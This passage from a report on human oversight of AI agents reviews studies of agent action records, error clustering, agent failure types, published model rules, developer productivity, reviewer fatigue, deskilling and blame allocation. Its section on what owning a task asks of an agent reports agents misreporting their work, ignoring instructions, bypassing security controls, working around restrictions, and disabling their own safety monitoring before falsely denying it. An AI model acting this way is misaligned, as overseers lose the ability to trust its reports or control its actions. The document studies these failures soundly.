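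Passing tests are a weak guarantee when the agent also writes the tests. In the coding experiment described earlier, people fixed only 39% of the defects that passed the automated checks. One developer in the interviews proposed a sounder shortcut, in which people would take full responsibility for the tests and never look at the code. The person would decide what counts as correct and the agent would decide how to achieve it, which is a clear form of subtask ownership. This works only if the tests cover everything that matters. The insurer's developer, for example, would need to have thought of testing a power cut in June with a claim in July.

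The interviews show that developers shift their effort from watching the agent to the beginning and end of its work. They cannot establish how many errors each kind of oversight catches. They took place in July and August 2025, mostly within one well-resourced company, and developers may describe their habits as more careful than they are.

### Finding an error in the agent's record

Most agents keep a record of their actions, often with explanations and screenshots, so a person can check the work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web and can ask the user to approve a plan or take over.

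In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 attempts that finished, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive. One saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

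The researchers then summarised the record as a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to the evidence, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions. For the aquarium task, the checklist would include the agent's assumption that the family would bring no guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the checklist.

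Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach seemed reasonable. A list of websites to visit can look sensible even if the agent misread a price on one of them.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full record, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant step and screenshot. New participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers were wrong.

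| | Ordinary record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows follow from the published averages. The detection rate was 54% with either display, so the new display's four-point gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false corrections. When participants found an error, they were faster with the new display, but the study is too small to rule out chance.

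The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, although its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The checklist showed a green tick next to a requirement if the agent had recorded it as met, even when it had not been. Participants may have taken those ticks for independent evidence. They also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

A list of assumptions still seems worth having, because it shows choices that a record of actions can hide. In the insurer's case, a developer can see in seconds that "the new limit applies according to the date of the claim" is wrong. The list would be more useful if something other than the agent checked it for omissions, since an agent cannot list an assumption it has not identified.

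### When to take back control

When nobody can watch an agent all the time, it helps to know when it most needs watching. Yan and colleagues start from the idea that errors come in clusters, because an agent carries the effects of one mistake into its next steps. If so, a recent error is a reason to supervise more closely for a while, even if the work looks fine again.

They use a Hawkes process, a type of model that seismologists also use for aftershocks. In a simplified version with one kind of error, the error rate at time t is

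λ(t) = μ + Σ a·exp(−b(t − tₖ))

where μ is the rate when nothing has gone wrong recently, and the sum runs over all past errors, which happened at times tₖ. Each error raises the rate by a, and the increase then fades at a speed set by b.

Suppose an agent normally makes 0.5 errors an hour, and each error raises that rate by 1 an hour, an increase that then halves every 20 minutes. Just after three errors in quick succession, the rate is about 3.5 an hour. If an hour passes without another error, the rate falls to about 0.9, and the developer can reasonably let the agent work alone again.

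In this example, each error causes about 0.48 further errors over time, which cause others in turn, so clustering nearly doubles the total. If checking halves the influence of past errors, the total falls to about 1.3 times what it would be without clustering. A check therefore corrects one error and also prevents some of those that would have followed.

Yan and colleagues looked for clusters of errors in records of 163 sessions with coding agents and 950 runs of agents doing multi-step tasks. In both sets, a model that took account of recent errors predicted later ones better than a model that did not. The evidence is preliminary. The coding test covered only 52 errors, and their labels were provisional. A difficult stretch of work could also produce a cluster even if no error caused another.

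The researchers then trained a program to decide, in a simulated project, when control should pass between a person and an AI system. With the AI system in charge at the start, the program gave the person control for 0.9% of the time if past errors had half their standard influence, 46.4% at the standard level and 73.6% at one and a half times that level. The person's share also depended heavily on cost, falling from 76.0% to 13.7% when the fixed cost of human work rose from 75% to 125% of its standard value.

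The program did better on the researchers' overall measure of benefits, risks and costs than leaving either the person or the AI system in charge throughout. But the simulation assumes the conditions that make switching worthwhile: errors come in clusters, human checking weakens the clusters, and the supervisor learns of every error immediately. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. A developer who has not noticed that the agent used the wrong date would see no cluster of errors, so it would seem safe to stop checking.

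For now, the model is most useful as an argument for checking an agent's next steps more closely after one confirmed mistake. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar rule. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. This returns control to people when there are signs of trouble, but in Anthropic's own test, people missed most dangerous commands.

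### What owning a task asks of an agent

A developer can leave an agent to do its part only if it does no more than it is authorized to do, asks when its instructions don't cover a situation, and reports truthfully what it did. If it might exceed its authority, she has to watch every action, and if she can't trust its reports, she has to redo the work to find out what happened.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, examined how agents fall short of this. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had handled a task. The model identified 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the cases into 23 types.

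| Type of failure | Share of reported cases |
|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected or agreed course | 11.5% |
| Misreporting what it did | 10.3% |
| Doing work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asking unnecessarily | 1.2% |

Several of these problems undermine the shortcuts developers use. If an agent can depart from an agreed plan, checking the plan is no substitute for checking the code. In one case, an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had left one unchanged. A developer who relied on the agent's summary would have had no reason to open that file.

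The shares do not measure how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys or alarms them and cannot post about failures they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read descriptions of five types of failure. The types these users had experienced most often were not the ones that appeared most often on Reddit. Excessive flattery, for example, made up 1.3% of the reported cases, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it.

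People in the survey expected the more serious types of failure to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types), which is the survey's most important result for supervision. Bypassing a security control scored an estimated 4.2 out of 5 for severity, while asking unnecessarily scored 1.9. These are opinions, not measured detection rates, and people may rate a failure as serious partly because they imagine it going unnoticed. But if they are roughly right, a developer who sees only minor failures cannot assume there are no major ones.

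Unnecessary questions have a low severity rating, but the approval data show that people who face a stream of questions stop reading them. It therefore makes more sense for an agent to ask when a wrong guess would do serious damage than to ask whenever it is in doubt. Suppose a question takes A$5 of the developer's time, and there is a 1% chance that the next command wipes a database that costs A$10,000 to restore. The expected loss is A$100, so asking is worthwhile if she answers correctly. If she catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the question prevents less than A$14 of that loss. Rare questions are worth more because she is more likely to think about each one.

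Agents already stop to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and these figures don't include questions it should have asked but didn't.

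### Published rules on when to ask or stop

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. If it cannot follow an instruction, it should say so openly.

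The same version sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank a developer's instructions, and those outrank a user's. Text that an agent finds on a web page or in a file has no authority by default. This matters for keeping an agent within its remit, because an agent that reads hundreds of files may find instructions from somebody else in one of them.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions do not cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists honesty among the five values, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model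 Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the new version also contains a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop the model.

These rules still leave the agent to decide when a gap in its instructions is large enough to justify a question. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling how their actions affect the outside world. An agent following that advice would choose a variable name without asking but ask before clearing a shared database. The date of the power cut falls between these two cases, since the edit is easy to reverse but could lead to months of wrong payouts if nobody notices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

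Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and recommends that other developers do the same with their models. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* warns that agents working with less human oversight have more room to misread what users intend. Anthropic also enforces some limits in Claude Code from outside the model. For example, the auto-mode classifier should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

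Limits outside the model matter because models may not behave as a company's written rules intend. OpenAI stated in the 2025 version of the Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported agents that had gone beyond their instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* covered two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

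These reports describe selected incidents and give no failure rate, but together they include failures to meet each of the three requirements for ownership. An organisation that gives an agent part of a job therefore needs limits that the agent cannot change and a record that the agent does not write. The insurer's developer could then let the agent edit code freely without access to the shared database, and could check the version-control system's list of changed files instead of the agent's summary.

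## Time, mental effort and skill

A developer saves time by reading a list of changed files instead of all the code, but she still has to do some checking. The human time a design requires depends on how long each check takes, how often the person has to repair something, and how many jobs reach her.

### A time account for 100 claims

Suppose a handler takes 10 minutes to settle a food claim by hand and 4 minutes to check an AI recommendation. Under full supervision, she checks all 100 claims. In the earlier example, when the AI system was wrong on 10% of claims, she changed about 8 of every 100 recommendations. Suppose each change takes 10 minutes because she settles the claim by hand.

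Under case allocation, the AI system passes her 30 claims. She spends a minute finding out why each claim came to her, then settles it by hand. She also spot-checks 10 of the 70 claims that the system settled alone. Under step allocation, the AI system gathers the facts for every claim, and she takes a minute to read each file and 4 minutes to decide. She also compares 10 of the files with the original documents, which takes 3 minutes per file.

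| Design | Her own share | Handoffs | Checks | Repairs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 1,000 | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| Full supervision | – | – | 400 | 80 | 480 |
| Case allocation | 300 | 30 | 40 | – | 370 |
| Step allocation | 400 | 100 | 30 | – | 530 |

These figures are invented, and small changes to them can change how the arrangements rank by time. The AI system passes on the claims that are difficult for it, and these probably take a person longer than average. If they take her 15 minutes each, case allocation needs 520 minutes, which is more than full supervision needs. The two take the same time at about 13.7 minutes per claim.

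The order also depends on how good the AI system is. With an error rate of 1%, the handler in the earlier example changed about 2.4 recommendations in every 100, so full supervision would still take 424 minutes. Nearly all of that time is spent checking, which takes just as long when there is no error. If the better system passed on only 10 claims instead of 30, case allocation would take 150 minutes.

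The totals are comparable only if the results are about equally accurate. The handler could save 300 minutes by cutting each check to one minute, but she would catch fewer errors. In the fact-checking experiment, however, case allocation more than halved human time while accuracy rose, and MASAI's radiologists found more cancers with far fewer readings.

### When checking takes longer than doing

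Let k be the time to check one item, r the share of items the reviewer changes, m the time each change takes and h the time to do the item by hand. Full supervision takes longer than working without AI when

k + r·m > h

With a 4-minute check and 10 minutes for each change, this happens only if the handler changes more than 60% of the recommendations. If she changes 8%, it happens when a check takes more than 9.2 minutes. Checks take that long when she can verify an answer only by working it out again. She can compare an A$250 total with three receipts in moments, but she may have to read the whole builder's report to check the estimate for a wrecked roof.

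Repairs can also take longer than the original work. If fixing faulty code takes 20 minutes and writing it would have taken 10, the threshold falls from 60% to 30%. A developer can limit the lost time by discarding the code and starting again, but she may spend a while on repairs before she realises that she should. The freelancers who handed whole tasks to an AI tool lost time this way.

### How long software developers take

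*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known timing experiment, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

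Checking accounted for part of the slowdown. According to screen recordings, developers spent 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they rejected more than 56%. That is close to the 60% rejection rate at which checking stopped saving time in the claims example, although rejecting a suggestion is quicker than settling a claim.

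Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code, small new projects or later AI systems. METR has since tried several ways to update it:

| Study | What METR compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, February–June 2025 | 16 developers with and without AI | 19% more time (95% interval: 2% to 39% more) |
| Trial from August 2025, returning developers | 10 developers with and without AI | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
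| Trial from August 2025, new recruits | 47 developers with and without AI | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Work records, January 2026 | 7 staff members' actual time and an AI system's estimate of their time without AI | 1.5 to 13 times as fast |
| Survey, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers' own estimates | 3 times as fast (median) |
| Pilot, November 2026 | People using a newer and an older AI model | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |

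METR (2026) calls the data from its second trial unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than the trial's results indicate.

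The larger estimates, by contrast, may overstate the gain. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats its figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In the survey, METR (2026) also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, well below the threefold gain in speed. People may use AI for tasks that have become quick but don't matter much, such as building a dashboard for data they could have read in a table. METR's own employees, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

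METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the newest study, avoids the problem of missing tasks. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot cannot show whether the 2025 slowdown has become a speedup, but better models evidently still save people time.

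These studies measure the effect of having AI tools, and none of them randomly assigned how people divided the work with AI. An individual developer's speed also may not be what limits her employer's output.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by Chen and Stratton (2026), follows about 700 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After companies adopted AI agents, their developers submitted 23% more code updates for review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share for changes. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. Their method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. If that assumption holds, delays in review offset much of the time developers saved writing code.

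### Why checking is tiring

Checking is demanding, even though the reviewer mostly reads. A claims handler who settles claims by hand at 10 minutes each makes 6 payment decisions an hour, but she makes 15 if she checks an AI system's recommendations at 4 minutes each. She also loses the small rests between judgments that she used to get from typing and looking things up, because the AI system now does both. She has to think of ways a plausible answer might be wrong, and keep the policy and the documents in mind while she compares them. If she finds nothing, she has no result to show for the effort. This strain differs from that of the uneventful watching that worried Bainbridge.

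Researchers usually measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from the 1980s. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. Suppose a handler rates her checking work 70, 10, 60, 65, 55 and 40 on these six scales. The simple average is 50. In the original version, she also compares the scales in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. If she picks mental demand 5 times out of 15, effort 4 times, time pressure 3 times, frustration twice and performance once, the weighted score is about 63. Two studies can therefore score the same work differently if only one uses the weights, and a single average can hide that a job is mentally exhausting but physically easy.

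Experimenters can also give people a second task and see how well they do it, since a demanding main task should leave less attention for it. Neither method shows that supervision always has the same effect. According to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), supervising the car left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload in some earlier studies, but was about as demanding as driving in others.

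### The "brain fry" survey

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. It defines brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. About 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*.

Workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than workers whose jobs involved little. Those who used AI to replace repetitive tasks reported less burnout, but ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* notes that they were not necessarily less mentally tired. The researchers explain that burnout questionnaires mostly measure physical and emotional distress, whereas mental fatigue comes from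 overtaxing attention and memory.

The pattern is what a supporter of subtask ownership would expect, but the survey is weak evidence for that design. The Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on how to organise work, ran it. Workers rated their own fatigue. Nobody assigned them to oversee AI or hand over tasks, so the pattern may arise because people in demanding jobs are more tired and have more AI tools to oversee. The question about brain fry asked whether they had suffered fatigue caused by AI, so they had to judge the cause themselves. One person can both supervise an AI agent and let software file her expenses, so the survey's two groups do not correspond to the two designs.

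The differences may still matter to employers. In *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that 34% of workers with brain fry intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those without it. She also describes an eight-month study of a US technology company with 200 employees, in which AI tools increased workloads. Full supervision saves the handler 520 minutes on 100 claims, but she will not get to rest in that time if her employer gives her another 108 claims to check.

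### When the automation stops working

A design that makes routine work quick and easy may leave people less prepared when something goes wrong. Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, mostly with students. They ranked the automation in each experiment by how much of the job it took over, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that ranges from −1 to 1.

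People with more automation tended to perform better while everything worked (an average of 0.51) but worse when the automation broke down and they had to take over (−0.34). They also tended to lose track of the situation (−0.29). They rated their workload slightly lower (−0.24), but the evidence for this was borderline. Ratings fell strongly in six experiments, rose strongly in two and showed no relationship with automation in four.

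The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the experiments that spanned this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. For an insurer, the shift comes between step allocation and full supervision, when the file starts to include a recommended payout. People who still choose the action themselves presumably keep a better understanding of the situation and can carry on when the recommendations stop.

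That makes the finding one of the better arguments for step allocation, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments. The method also recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, so it can show the direction of the effect but not how much an insurer would lose. In these breakdowns, the automation stopped altogether. An AI system that keeps working but recommends the wrong amount is a different problem, because the handler doesn't know she needs to take over.

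An experiment on pilots supports keeping the final choice with the person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they worked this way than under full automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that anyone can predict from such experiments how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that designers cannot foresee.

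### Do people lose the skill?

Taking over is harder for somebody who is out of practice. The study that drew most attention to this risk was *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It examined four Polish centres where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system to point out growths on the screen, but the study included only colonoscopies that doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

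The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that this extra work could have tired or hurried the doctors. He also asks whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, or had only changed their habits.

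Two details in the results support his doubts. The centres switched the AI system on and off by date, so the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it and had plenty of practice. When they used it, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues think exposure to AI had lowered the doctors' unaided performance, which would also make AI look more useful in randomised trials than it is. A change in the patients or the schedule could equally have lowered detection both with and without AI. Advanced adenomas are the more dangerous kind, and the number per patient did not change.

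Sánchez searched for direct evidence that clinicians who use AI lose skill, and found only the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since tested this more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used an AI system. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

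| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI system. Neither group's results after the system was removed differed significantly from its results before, so the doctors seem to have neither learned nor forgotten much. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets another colonoscopy study as a sign that doctors learn from AI over time.

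### What each design gives people practice in

Colonoscopy with AI resembles full supervision in that the doctor sees every patient and decides about every mark the AI makes. But she also searches the bowel herself, while a handler who receives a finished recommendation need not do a comparable search. No study has compared how well people keep their skills under different designs, so the table is an inference from the work each design leaves to people.

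| Design | What the handler practises | What she seldom practises |
|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | Judging finished answers on every kind of claim | Reaching an answer from the documents |
| Case allocation | The whole job, on difficult claims | Ordinary claims |
| Step allocation | Deciding whether and how much to pay | Reading receipts and finding the policy clause |

How much a skill gap matters depends on whether the handler will ever need that skill. An insurer may not care if its handlers forget how to type out receipts, but it will have a problem if the AI system fails during a storm and nobody can settle a claim without its recommendation.

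Practice takes fairly little extra time. Under full supervision, a handler could settle 5 of every 100 claims before seeing the AI system's answer. These would take 10 minutes each instead of 4, adding 30 minutes to the 480. Under case allocation, the insurer could send her 5 ordinary claims that the system would otherwise have settled, adding 50 minutes. If the insurer chose these claims at random, they could replace some of the spot checks.

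New staff need more than this. The Polish doctors had learned to do colonoscopies long before AI arrived, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100. A claims handler who joins an insurer where the AI system drafts every decision has no earlier skill to preserve. She would have to settle many claims by hand first, including the easy ones she would not see under case allocation.

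## Who answers for a mistake

A claims handler who is out of practice at settling claims may still have to sign every decision. Suppose three customers send in the same photograph of a spoiled fridge, the AI system recommends paying all three, and a different handler approves each payment. When the insurer discovers the fraud, it asks who was responsible for the mistake.

That question covers who caused the error, who could have prevented it and who is held accountable, and here the answers differ. The AI system caused the error by judging each claim separately, and the handlers let it through. The claims manager had the most power to prevent it, because she could have bought software that compares photographs across claims. Each handler saw one photograph and had nothing to compare it with, but the insurer may still hold the handlers to account because their names are on the approvals.

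### Blame without control

The handlers are in what Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

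Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious mistake, but they had been relying on wrong information. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that set off the accident.

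Rules can create a crumple zone before anything goes wrong. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. They also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot still counts as having worked, and only the pilot can be blamed. An insurer could get the same result by calling everything its AI system produces a "recommendation", since a wrong recommendation does no harm until a handler approves it.

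In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver bore some of the blame because she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But she was doing the kind of monitoring that people do badly, and she had not chosen to disable the automatic braking.

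People sometimes blame the machine or its manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the accidents became public. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern in news coverage, so they can't show how often operators are wrongly blamed.

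### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Governments often make human oversight a condition of using an algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm, and seven said that human involvement must be "meaningful".

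Green argues that most of these policies require people to do something they cannot do reliably. He cites evidence, consistent with the earlier sections, that people defer to bad advice and overrule good advice. The policies also make matters worse by giving false reassurance. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing because they could decide how much weight to give it. If the score is wrong, the company that sold it can point to the judge's discretion. Green says such arrangements let vendors and agencies "foist accountability for algorithmic harms onto lower-level human operators".

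Green's verdict on human ability is too sweeping. Reviewers improve on an AI system in some settings, particularly when they are better at the task than the system is. Green cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overruled many of an algorithm's errors. But the policies are still flawed, because a rule that merely requires a reviewer can be met whether or not the reviewer catches errors.

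He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review this before the agency could use the algorithm. The people who chose the system would then have to answer for it, as well as the official who uses it. A private insurer could adapt the idea by replacing the public review with a senior manager's sign-off on the measured detection and false-correction rates.

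### What a named person adds

Supporters of human review can reply that somebody has to answer to the customer, and software can't. Elish agrees that this is a reasonable basis for holding people accountable. A named handler can explain a refusal, listen to an objection and reopen the claim. The handler can also reject a recommendation she thinks is wrong.

Compensation, however, has to come from the insurer, because a salaried claims handler cannot pay for a roof that the insurer wrongly refused to cover. Putting her name on the decision gives the customer someone to talk to, but does not increase the money available if the decision is wrong.

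Her explanation is also worth less if she did not make the decision herself. A handler who approved a recommendation after a quick look can quote the policy clause but may not know why the AI system valued the food at A$180 instead of A$250. Under step allocation, she set the amount and can give her own reasons. This argument for step allocation does not depend on its error rate, but no experiment has tested whether customers get better explanations that way.

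Supporters of review can also argue that crumple zones come from bad working conditions, not from review itself. In the earlier example, a proper check takes 4 minutes, but a handler with a quota of 30 claims an hour would have only 2 minutes for each. The manager who set that quota has in effect decided how many errors get through. It is fairer to ask the handler why she approved a claim for the wrong date if she had 4 minutes, the original receipts and the authority to refuse.

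Even under good conditions, she may miss an error. Careful, well-trained people missed many in the experiments described earlier. An employer that holds reviewers accountable therefore needs to know what share of errors a conscientious person would catch, or it will punish some reviewers for ordinary human limits.

### How people divide blame between a person and an AI system

In four online experiments with 1,801 people, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that participants tended to blame the human rather than the machine when a human-AI team made a mistake (*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*). Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank and had made a mistake. One member was always human, and the other was either a second employee or an AI system. The story did not reveal which member had caused the mistake.

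Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant a larger share for the first team member, who was human. In some versions, participants imagined being that person.

| Person judged | Mistake | Score with a human partner | Score with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Discrimination (first experiment) | 41 | 48 |
| Another employee | Falsified financial information | 51 | 65 |
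| Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 54 | 65 |
| Participant | Loans too large to repay | 48 | 59 |
| Another employee | Discrimination (fourth experiment) | 55 | 64 |
| Participant | Discrimination (fourth experiment) | 45 | 56 |

In every comparison, participants held the human member more responsible when the partner was an AI system rather than a human. Participants in the second experiment also rated how freely each member could act, and saw the AI system as more constrained than a human colleague. This difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the increase in the human member's responsibility. The researchers did not vary the AI system's freedom directly, so the evidence that the difference in freedom causes the increase is weaker than the evidence that the increase occurs.

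The scale also forced participants to blame either the employee or the AI system. They could not blame the manager who set up the team, the company that built the AI system, or the bank, which the customer can sue in a real dispute. Someone who thought the bank was at fault may have chosen the employee as its nearest representative.

The experiments also did not compare full supervision with subtask ownership, because both team members worked on the same applications. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if the AI system had broad authority, or if procedures left the person little choice. They did not test this, although it would matter to an organisation choosing between the two designs.

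### Jurors and radiologists who disagree with AI

In a hospital, it can be clear that the AI system was right and the doctor was wrong. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, has studied how jurors might react. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that his team recruited 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

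Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which participants judged a radiologist who had missed a patient's bleeding. The mistake and the harm were the same in every version of the story. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI system had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

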